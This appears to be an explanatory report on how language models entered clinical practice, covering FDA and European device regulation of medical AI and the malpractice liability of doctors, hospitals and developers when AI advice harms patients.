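The most quoted figure on use comes from the American Medical Association, which found that the share of physicians using AI in practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* (Yost, Callas and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and points out that it includes documentation and scheduling tools, so it doesn't mean that four in five doctors ask a model for diagnoses. OpenEvidence's figure is closer to that kind of use, but it counts people who used one product in a month, however briefly. Access figures are even weaker evidence of use. In July 2026, *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026) reported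 a rollout of Microsoft's AI assistant across Britain's National Health Service, but the number in the title doesn't show how many clinicians had started using it.

### Why writing came first

Hospitals approved writing tools before diagnostic ones partly because doctors can check the writing more easily. After a consultation, a doctor can compare the note with their memory of what the patient said, although they still miss many errors. Doctors often ask a model for a diagnosis because they don't know the answer, so a plausible mistake is harder for them to recognise.

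Hospitals can also find out quickly whether a scribe is useful. The record software logs the time spent on notes, and a survey can measure burnout within weeks. Judging diagnostic advice takes longer because a hospital has to follow patients to see who got better, and a missed cancer may not become apparent for a year. Makers of writing tools could also more easily argue that their products were not medical devices.

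Using models for writing is only relatively safe, as the harm ratings of the London summaries show. A wrong dose in a discharge summary can hurt a patient as easily as one in a treatment plan.

The order also applies mainly to what hospitals bought. By 2026, individual doctors were asking language models about treatment in large numbers, and privacy law may help to explain why that use could spread without hospitals' involvement. A scribe records an identifiable patient, so the hospital needs a contract with the maker and usually a connection to the hospital's record software. A doctor can ask which antibiotic is safe in kidney failure without naming anyone, so that question needs neither, even though the answer may affect the patient far more than a well-written note would.

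## When a language model counts as a medical device

Whether a language model is a medical device depends mostly on its intended use, which is the purpose its maker states. A regulator may therefore treat one product as a medical device and another as ordinary software, even if both run on the same model and give the same advice about the same patient.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. AI is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, according to a summary by the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank. The FDA doesn't typically regulate AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing.

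A maker can sometimes change a product so that it no longer counts as a medical device. The FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes a fitness wristband, about a feature that gave users blood pressure information. *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Whoop changed the feature enough to meet the FDA's requirements for wellness products. A disclaimer alone may not be enough, because the FDA can also infer a product's purpose from its advertising, its design and how the maker sells it.

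### ChatGPT's terms in 2023

OpenAI's March 2023 usage policies prohibited people from using its models to tell someone whether they had a health condition or how to treat one. The company said it had not fine-tuned (further trained) the models to provide medical information, and that nobody should use them for "diagnostic or treatment services for serious medical conditions". Companies that used the models in consumer medical products had to tell users about the AI and its limitations.

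ChatGPT still answered medical questions under these terms, as the exam studies showed. But the terms made it hard to argue that OpenAI was selling a diagnostic product, so ChatGPT stayed outside device law. OpenAI has kept this position even for a dedicated health product, ChatGPT Health, which it launched for consumers in January 2026 and described as not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

A doctor who consulted ChatGPT about a diagnosis in 2023 was breaking OpenAI's terms but probably not device law, because the FDA regulates products and generally leaves doctors' decisions to other authorities. ChatGPT had not been cleared as a medical device. For most moderate-risk devices, clearance means the maker has shown the FDA that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. New kinds of device and high-risk devices go through other reviews. In every case, the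 FDA examines evidence for a stated use, and the maker must report serious injuries afterwards. OpenAI had submitted no such evidence for ChatGPT and had no such duty to report, so a hospital that used it for diagnosis had to do its own testing or use it untested.

### The American exemption for decision support

In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from device regulation. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of the law's criteria, which the FDA explains in guidance it revised in January 2026.

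1. **The software doesn't analyse images or signals.** A model that reads a scan, a heart tracing or a continuous stream of glucose readings fails. A model that reads the radiologist's written report can pass.
2. **It works with ordinary medical information.** The FDA takes this to mean information that clinicians would normally discuss with each other or with a patient, and whose relevance to the decision is well understood. Symptoms, single test results and published guidelines all qualify.
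3. **It gives recommendations to a health professional.** Software that advises patients or their families fails. The professional must also remain the one who decides. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave one specific answer, instead of a list of options, as failing this criterion. Since January 2026 it has said that it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The product may still be a device in law.
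4. **The professional can review the basis for the recommendation.** The law's purpose here is that clinicians shouldn't rely primarily on the software. The FDA expects makers to explain in plain language how the software works, what data lie behind it and what its limits are. Software for emergencies is unlikely to qualify, because the clinician has no time to check it.

The fourth criterion is difficult for language models to meet. A model can give reasons for its answer, but it generates them the same way it generates the answer, and they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A link to a guideline is more useful because a doctor can read the guideline.

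The criterion also requires only that clinicians be *able* to check, so a product could meet the legal test even if its users often miss its mistakes, as users did in the Kenyan clinics.

### Three products under the test

The table assumes each product handles only text. The exemption matters only for a product that would otherwise be a device, so the maker's stated purpose comes first.

| | Drafted reply to a patient | Ranked diagnoses for a physician | Chatbot advising a patient |
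|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary medical information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advises a professional | Yes, if a clinician reads it first | Yes | No |
| Basis open to review | Often not | Yes, if it shows its sources | Makes no difference |

A tool that drafts replies about appointments is administrative and doesn't need the exemption. The draft about the sore elbow at UC San Diego is harder to classify, because it suggested an x-ray or physical therapy. If the maker had intended the tool to give such advice, it would have needed the exemption, and it might have failed the fourth criterion because it gave no reasons. But the tool was meant to save typing, and one stray suggestion doesn't change that. If most drafts contained clinical advice and the maker knew it, it would be hard to argue that the tool only helps with writing. Sending the drafts without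 a clinician's review would rule out the exemption.

The ranked list is close to what Congress intended, because it offers several options and the physician chooses among them. A tool that answers doctors' questions with links to the medical literature, as OpenEvidence does, also fits this description fairly well. It would no longer fit if it also analyzed the patient's CT scan or told a stroke team whether to start treatment immediately.

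A chatbot that advises patients can't meet the third criterion, however well its advice is explained. If its maker intends it to diagnose people or choose their treatment, it is a device. This strictness is sensible because patients are usually less able than doctors to recognise bad advice. However, a company that offers a chatbot for general information doesn't need the exemption. A person with chest pain could get the same advice from a regulated chatbot and an unregulated one, and the unregulated one would probably have far more users.

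### Why language models are hard to clear

By August 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most did not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. This is partly because the usual way of testing medical software works poorly for language models.

A conventional program that asks about 20 symptoms and accepts only yes or no has 2²⁰ possible inputs, or about a million, and a computer can try them all. A chatbot accepts anything the patient types, over many messages. The FDA acknowledges that for such devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual testing, as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

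Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives dangerous advice on 2% of attempts at one wording of a question, a tester who asks it ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing the error (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and would have to ask that same wording about 150 times to have a 95% chance.

The language model in a medical product may change after the product is tested. Most makers of medical products build on a model owned by another company, which can update it for its own reasons. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) points out that even if the model stays the same, a product can change when its safeguards or data sources do. The Norwegian Directorate of Health notes that the maker often can't examine the model's training data. The directorate adds that, as of November 2024, the FDA had not approved any device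 that keeps learning during use.

A maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA describing the changes it plans to make and how it will test the result, and then make those changes without a new application. This works less well if the change comes from a supplier that the maker doesn't control.

Language models are also hard to keep within their intended use. The Norwegian directorate gives the example of a tool that its maker intended as a writing aid, but that adds a diagnosis nobody discussed when it summarises a consultation.

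The FDA cleared a product from the American company UpDoc on 23 December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a narrow function under a clinician's supervision, in which a language model handles the conversation on top of a fixed protocol. This design avoids much of the testing problem because a reviewer can check the protocol as usual. For the same reason, the clearance is little help to a company that wants the model itself to decide on treatment.

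### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that use generative AI. The agency states on its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers.

In the paper's framework, risk depends on how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent devices only give information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack. In order of increasing independence, the others direct someone to do something, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone.

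Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, describes the FDA's examples of how risk varies. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high-risk, even though the device only provides text. Among devices that act by themselves, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

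Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't move a device down the first scale. The FDA would also assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions. It would count excessive caution as a fault too, since sending everyone to the emergency department does harm. Devices for patients might need stricter controls because patients are less likely to recognise an error, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports.

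#### Tests of competence

The FDA is considering a way of assessing AI that is similar to how doctors are assessed. Doctors take exams, work under supervision and face further checks during their careers, without being tested on every patient they might meet. Companies would test the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, because the underlying model alone may behave differently.

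The first stage would be a set of benchmarks covering up to ten areas, depending on the product. Some concern safety, such as whether the device recognises an emergency, stays within its intended use and admits uncertainty. Others cover clinical knowledge, dose calculations, communication and gathering information, including asking follow-up questions. The device would also have to give consistent answers when the tester rewords a question, and work for people with different dialects and levels of literacy.

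Next would come what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data
- a silent trial, in which the device runs on current patients but staff don't see its output (the FDA calls this shadow deployment)
- consultations with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' assessments of the device's work on real cases
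- a study that follows patients forward in time, sometimes with random assignment.

Not every device would need the last of these. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards are quite different, since a product could match the London doctors' discharge summaries, many of which needed more than minor changes, and still fall well short of a panel's consensus.

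The FDA would also allow a language model to grade the answers, provided it was independent of both the product's maker and the developer of the underlying model. An independent AI checker would still be poor at noticing omissions, so a device could pass despite leaving out an important warning.

#### Monitoring after sale

The FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" if the maker monitors the device closely once it is in use. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

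It also suggests that developers of language models could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the FDA, such as where the training data came from and how the developer will announce updates. Makers of medical products could then refer to the file in their own applications. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a gel capsule maker giving the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company. However, a company that sells its model to many industries may see little reason to do the paperwork for medicine alone.

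### What people told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales in principle but asks for objective criteria for placing a device on them. It argues that without such criteria, companies will describe similar products differently, and a small difference in wording could lead to a very different regulatory burden.

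The Chamber also opposes treating devices meant for patients to use as riskier by default. A tool that collects points to raise at a future appointment is much less dangerous than one that tells the patient to change a dose today. This is a fair objection to a blanket rule, though the two tools already fall at different points on the FDA's scales.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would prefer that companies show how well a device performs particular tasks. The two approaches may be more similar than they sound, because the FDA would choose benchmarks to suit each device's intended use. But the word matters if it leads buyers to assume that a device that passed the benchmarks can do whatever a licensed doctor can.

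In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a commentary published on a law firm's blog, Lenz (2026) argues that the two stages are mostly familiar device testing under new names. More importantly, she criticizes the FDA for not explaining how a maker should specify what a device with variable outputs is supposed to do. Without that specification, nobody can determine what score counts as a pass.

People disagree most clearly about the proposal to rely more on monitoring. Innolitics strongly supports it, arguing that a study before sale covers one version of the model and one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells services to such companies, but its point about versions is sound. However, monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, and only if somebody looks for it or reports it. Users may do this less over time, as at the Belgian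 hospital. Lenz notes that FDA guidance has previously allowed less study before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for a device's safety and performance because, they say, developers are best placed to evaluate it.

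Stakeholders were similarly split after the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI, in November 2024. RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach* reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, considered the existing rules sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted substantial changes to how the FDA evaluates products before sale. The consumer group Public Citizen asked for stricter requirements in comments that also predate the discussion paper.

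The FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which products are devices. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington calls this a critical question for many developers and says formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan two years later, and the main guidance years after that.

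### A pilot that starts before authorisation

Through a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA is already letting a few products reach patients before it authorises them. The pilot covers devices that help people with certain chronic diseases, and they must be used in care provided under ACCESS. In this new scheme, Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, pays for measurable improvements in health.

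The notice of the pilot in the Federal Register (2025) lists the rules that the FDA might not enforce for a participating company. They include premarket authorisation, the requirements for experimental devices, and the regulations on informed consent and ethics review in research. In return, companies must collect and report data on how patients do. The FDA will decide which rules not to enforce for each device, and it describes the devices as "certain low risk digital health devices".

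Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a news item from September, names four companies in the pilot: Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind. In July, the FDA listed only Dexcom on its own page, *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), and promised updates. Dexcom's program gives people glucose data, tailored guidance and "AI insights", and is meant to help with screening for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. The FDA doesn't say whether those insights come from a language model, and it states that it has not yet evaluated how well the selected devices work for the uses in the pilot.

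"Bypasses" is a little strong, because a company that offers its device outside ACCESS loses the pilot's protection, and the FDA expects participants to apply for authorisation eventually, according to *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot is also small. The FDA (2026) plans to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas, or about 40 in total. Still, patients will use these products before the FDA knows whether they work. A payment scheme that rewards better health gives companies a reason to collect good data, but without a comparison group it may be hard to tell whether the device caused the improvement.

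### Europe and Prof. Valmed

European Union law also depends on the maker's intended purpose, so it excludes general-purpose chatbots for much the same reason as American law does. But the EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that advises doctors. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

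From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that audits the company and reviews its evidence. Software that produces a ranked list of diagnoses would therefore need outside certification in Europe, even if an American company could sell it in the United States without any review. The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need this certification as high-risk and adds further requirements, including human oversight.

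Prof. Valmed, from Germany, became the first product based on a language model to be certified as a medical device in the EU when it received a class IIb certificate in 2025. It answers health professionals' questions by searching a library of checked medical documents, so a doctor can compare the answer with its source. In *Blocking the Reflection*, Verhees, Wiest and colleagues (2026) described it as the only such system for decisions about individual patients that had device status in the EU in January 2026, and they expected others to follow. Others may have been certified since, but a new certificate could easily go unnoticed because the EU only began to make registration in its public database of devices compulsory in May 2026.

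Prof. Valmed's certificate shows that a language model can meet the European requirements, at least when it works from a fixed library and is used by a professional. A maker can often support an application with published literature and performance tests, without a randomised trial, so the certificate doesn't establish that patients do better when their doctors use the model.

European hospitals can also make devices for their own patients without a certificate. They must have a quality system, keep the device within the institution and justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs. The last condition gets harder to meet as companies certify more products.

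### The United Kingdom

In March 2023, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) wrote that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims for it. It said a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably would be one. The British rules derive from an older EU law that puts much medical software in class I, the lowest class, where manufacturers themselves declare that their products comply. The government plans to move some of this software into higher classes, and in September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

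Britain is stricter about AI scribes than the United States, where hospitals generally buy them as documentation tools. In April 2025, NHS England told hospitals and general practices that scribes using generative AI to summarise consultations would probably count as medical devices, and that suppliers should register them with the MHRA in class I or above. Registration makes the supplier responsible for reporting serious incidents, but in class I no outside body checks whether a scribe's notes are accurate before doctors start using it.

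## Who is liable when the advice is wrong

Device regulators decide whether a company may sell a product, but their rules mostly don't determine who pays if the product's advice injures someone. Courts decide that afterwards, using rules that judges developed for doctors, hospitals and manufacturers long before language models existed.

### An unusual dose

In a hypothetical case that legal researchers often use, a patient named Ella has ovarian cancer, and her hospital's AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose that differs from the usual one. Her doctor prescribes that dose, and it makes her worse.

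To win a malpractice claim, Ella has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes these elements as broadly the same in the United States and Germany. The duty is easy to show, because Ella was the doctor's patient. Causation may be harder, because someone with ovarian cancer might have got worse on the usual dose too.

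The main dispute would probably be about breach, which means falling below the standard of care. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* defines this standard as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. Other oncologists would testify about whether a careful colleague might have chosen that dose. The doctor would have a strong defence if good trials supported the dose for patients like Ella and the doctor had read them, but the computer's recommendation alone would be a weak defence.

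Ella could also sue the hospital. A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it can also be negligent in how it chooses and supervises its tools. Medical Economics (2025) lists validation, training and auditing among the duties that come with using AI. If the hospital's pharmacists had reported that the system miscalculated doses for patients with weak kidneys, and the hospital had kept using it, Ella might have a claim against the hospital even if her doctor had acted reasonably.

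A patient who sues the developer would most likely claim product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from products with an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. Some of these claims don't require proof of carelessness. However, American courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, particularly when it only gives information or advice, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. Plaintiffs have a better argument when the software is part of a physical device or the company advertises its effect on patients' health.

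In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The judge limited the claims to the app's design, as opposed to the ideas in its output. A wrong dose recommended by a language model could count as either. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

Even if the software counts as a product, Ella may struggle to prove that it was defective. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, points out that patients may not be able to find out how an AI product works or propose a reasonable alternative design. Nobody can point to the part of a language model that produced the wrong dose. Her lawyers might do better to argue that the developer should have added an ordinary program to block doses outside a safe range.

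### The safest choice for the doctor

Before ChatGPT existed, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked through eight versions of such a case in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. They varied whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its advice was right, and whether the physician followed it. The table applies their analysis to Ella's dose. It assumes that a doctor who rejects one dose gives the other, and that the wrong dose always causes an injury.

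| The AI recommends | The advice is | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard dose | Right | No injury, no liability | Injury and liability |
| The standard dose | Wrong | Injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| An unusual dose | Right | No injury, no liability | Injury, no liability |
| An unusual dose | Wrong | Injury and liability | No injury, no liability |

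A doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases, and in both the patient received nonstandard care and suffered an injury. A doctor who gives the standard dose is never liable, even when it is wrong for that patient.

Suppose the AI is right in 90 of every 100 cases where it recommends an unusual dose. If doctors followed it every time, 10 patients would be injured, and all 10 would have a good claim. If doctors rejected it every time, 90 patients would be injured, and none would have a good claim. Patients do better if doctors follow the advice whenever it is right more than half the time, but a doctor who cared only about lawsuits would reject it even if it were right 99% of the time.

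Price and colleagues concluded that the safest legal use of AI was "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. They saw this as a problem because AI that only confirms what doctors would have done anyway can't improve their decisions. But doctors also have choices that the table leaves out. Ella's doctor could look up the evidence for the unusual dose, ask a colleague, or explain the uncertainty to Ella and let her choose.

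Doctors' incentives would change if using AI became part of the standard of care. A doctor who followed a wrong recommendation could argue that careful colleagues also follow the system, while one who rejected a correct recommendation might be liable. In the example, the 90 patients whose doctors rejected good advice would have a claim, so following the AI would become the safer choice for the doctor. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected reliance on AI to become a defence "well before physicians are held liable for rejecting AI recommendations".

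Medicine in general has not reached that point. *Augmentation or erosion?* states that using AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. The standard will probably change one task at a time. If most radiologists use AI to check for bleeding in the brain, a court may eventually expect all radiologists to do so, but that would have little bearing on whether an oncologist should ask a chatbot about a dose.

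### What mock jurors think

In the United States, ordinary jurors usually decide whether a doctor was careful enough, and experiments suggest they don't follow the rule in the table. In 2023 Tacconelli and colleagues showed each of 1,202 American adults one of four versions of Ella's case. In all four, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table below rearranges the average ratings by the dose Ella received.

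| Dose Ella received | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Jurors rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was. They rated the doctor 0.29 points higher for giving Ella the standard dose, whatever the AI had recommended. Under the rule in the table, only the dose would matter, but these jurors gave at least as much weight to the AI's agreement. A doctor who received a nonstandard recommendation therefore gained no clear protection by rejecting it. Tacconelli and colleagues found the ratings for accepting and rejecting such advice statistically equivalent, although their test could have missed a small difference.

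The researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the court. The physicians rated a nonstandard dose at about 6.1 when the AI had recommended it and 5.3 when it hadn't.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock trials in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient more often when AI had flagged the problem than when AI had missed it too. When AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

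The lead researcher, Michael Bernstein of Brown University, worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves whenever they disagree with the AI. This is the opposite of the danger in the 2019 analysis, that doctors would ignore good advice. Neither kind of experiment reproduces a real trial, where jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case. The radiology systems also read images rather than give written advice. But the results make it hard to argue that the law simply rewards doctors for ignoring AI.

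### Legal advice about ChatGPT in 2023

ChatGPT was a harder case for doctors than Ella's system, which the hospital had chosen and used routinely. In *ChatGPT and Physicians' Malpractice Risk* (May 2023), Mello and Guha noted that lawyers usually told physicians to use language models to "augment, not replace" their judgment. They thought physicians might reasonably find this unhelpful, since no competent physician would follow a model blindly. According to a summary from Stanford University, where both worked, they advised using chatbots only to supplement traditional sources because chatbots were not yet accurate enough for more.

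The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2023) described providers as "highly likely" to be liable for bad AI-generated advice, especially if they should have known better. Some experts therefore recommended using ChatGPT only for tasks such as filling in forms, summarising and putting medical jargon into plain language.

The law was less clear when a patient consulted ChatGPT alone. A malpractice claim depends on a professional's duty to a patient, and a chatbot is not a licensed professional. Health law scholars Claudia Haupt and Mason Marks considered whether medical uses of models like GPT needed new forms of regulation, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Haupts' "AI-generated Medical Advice—GPT and Beyond" Published in JAMA*.

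All of this was prediction. *Generative AI in Health Care and Liability Risks for Physicians* (Duffourc and Gerke, July 2023) stated that no American court had yet considered liability for an injury caused by relying on AI-generated information.

### The HeartWise case

The decision lawyers cite most often in this area is about older software. In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a heart defect, went to an Alabama clinic to have his heart checked. The clinic used a screening program from a company called HeartWise. Staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked each result as normal or abnormal. Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. Seventeen days after a nurse practitioner went through the report with him, he collapsed and died of an inherited heart condition.

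His widow sued the clinic, its doctors and HeartWise. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, FindLaw). The company's licence agreement gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", so the doctors were responsible for interpreting the tests and making the diagnosis.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes HeartWise's escape from liability to this agreement, but the court also noted that the widow had neither alleged nor offered evidence that the software's rules were inaccurate or that HeartWise had entered the data wrongly. A patient who could prove that a model produced a wrong dose would have a stronger case on this point.

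However, the court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over its marketing, which had promised "comprehensive" screening and an end to "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". So a licence that leaves every decision to the doctor may not protect a company that advertises its software as able to do the doctor's job. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors for procedural reasons, and sent the case back to the lower court.

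That decision came more than seven years after Sampson died. If a lawsuit over an injury in late 2023 took as long, the appeal ruling would come in about 2031. The shortage of rulings on language models is therefore weak evidence that they rarely injure anyone.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract between a hospital and a developer can't stop Ella from suing either of them, but it can determine who eventually pays. Suppose a jury awards her $1 million and holds the hospital 60% responsible and the developer 40%. If the hospital has agreed to cover the developer's losses from such claims, which is called indemnifying it, the hospital pays the whole $1 million. Ella gets the same amount, but the developer has less financial reason to fix the model.

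In KevinMD's *clinical ai liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), a clinician complains about vendor terms that put all the risk of the model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. The clinician argues that such disclaimers were acceptable for scheduling software but not for software that writes a suicide risk assessment. According to Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, published a liability framework in October 2026 in which it challenges vendors' indemnification clauses.

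Hospitals are also in a "standoff" with the companies that make the strongest models over who will control AI agents and answer for what they do, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports Anderson's view that in most American states the healthcare provider is still liable when a clinician uses an AI tool.

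Malpractice insurance normally covers a doctor's negligence, but terms vary, and a doctor's policy may not protect the company that made the software. In ChatGPT's early days, MDedge reported that no insurance product for AI was on the market. Tanner reports that by October 2026 Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance while testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah. Anderson thinks this may be a sign that technology companies will accept shared liability, although one company's policy doesn't show that others can buy similar cover at a reasonable price. *AI and malpractice risk* (Caesar, 2026) reports that an executive at The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, said in February that the legal system "remains ill-equipped to handle the risk AI presents".

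### The law in late 2026

No widely reported court decision has settled whether a doctor is negligent for following a language model's advice, or for ignoring it. Hogan Lovells finds little case law on injuries from medical AI and no clear framework for claims against its developers. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, which may be true of AI in general.

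On 22 July 2026 a former pastor from Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had practised medicine without a licence, according to Doximity's *What Happens When Chatbots Give Medical Advice?*. In England, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. An opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* reports both the claims and the referrals, neither of which is a finding of fault.

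American state laws have mostly confirmed that people are responsible for the AI they use. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates.

The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that physicians are responsible for how they use AI and should be ready to explain why they followed its advice. Boards can discipline a doctor for carelessness even if no patient was injured, so a doctor who never checks a model's advice risks discipline.

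The European Union has made the largest change. Its revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that companies put on the market after that date. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* describes the 2022 proposal for this directive as removing the need to prove a specific fault in the algorithm. Patients must still prove that the product was defective and that it injured them, but a court can presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

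The directive doesn't cover whether Ella's doctor was careless. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that doctors in the EU may choose their methods but must meet a professional standard, and there isn't one yet for AI. They must also tell the patient in detail about the risks of a new method. If Ella lived in the EU, she might therefore have a claim against the developer for a defective product and another against her doctor for not explaining that the dose was unusual.

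### How much liability delayed deployment

Liability is a poor explanation for the lack of deployments in early 2023. Malpractice law was essentially the same in October 2023, when the Permanente group began giving AI scribes to thousands of doctors. Scribes spread quickly even though a doctor who signs a note containing an allergy the scribe invented can be liable for the consequences. By 2026, doctors were also asking OpenEvidence millions of questions about treatment, with no court decision to reassure them.

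Surveys and interviews suggest that doctors mostly accept the risk. Medical Economics describes focus groups in which 18 American and European surgeons generally agreed that they would keep final responsibility even when they used AI. *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the average number of ways physicians use AI has more than doubled, to 2.3, although many of these are clerical.

Liability probably influenced what hospitals bought more than when they bought it. The first language models they bought did the kind of paperwork that some experts had recommended as the safer use of ChatGPT. But hospitals had other reasons to start with paperwork, so it's hard to isolate the effect of liability.

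The effect is clearer for systems that act with little supervision. Anderson told Tanner that health systems are "deeply concerned" about using AI agents for high-risk tasks, where clinicians may not know why the agent made a decision. Hospitals can't count on a clinician to catch mistakes if the system is meant to work without one.

### Should developers pay?

In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when a product they require causes harm.

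The best argument for holding developers liable is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the injury most easily. A developer can correct a dosing error once for every hospital, whereas thousands of doctors would each have to notice it. Bettelheim reports the AMA's example of a model that uses incomplete laboratory results to make a plausible recommendation, one a physician may have no way to verify. Clinicians also miss many errors even when they can check, so making clinicians pay for every error won't prevent them all. A developer can include the cost of injuries in its price, which would make unsafe products more expensive.

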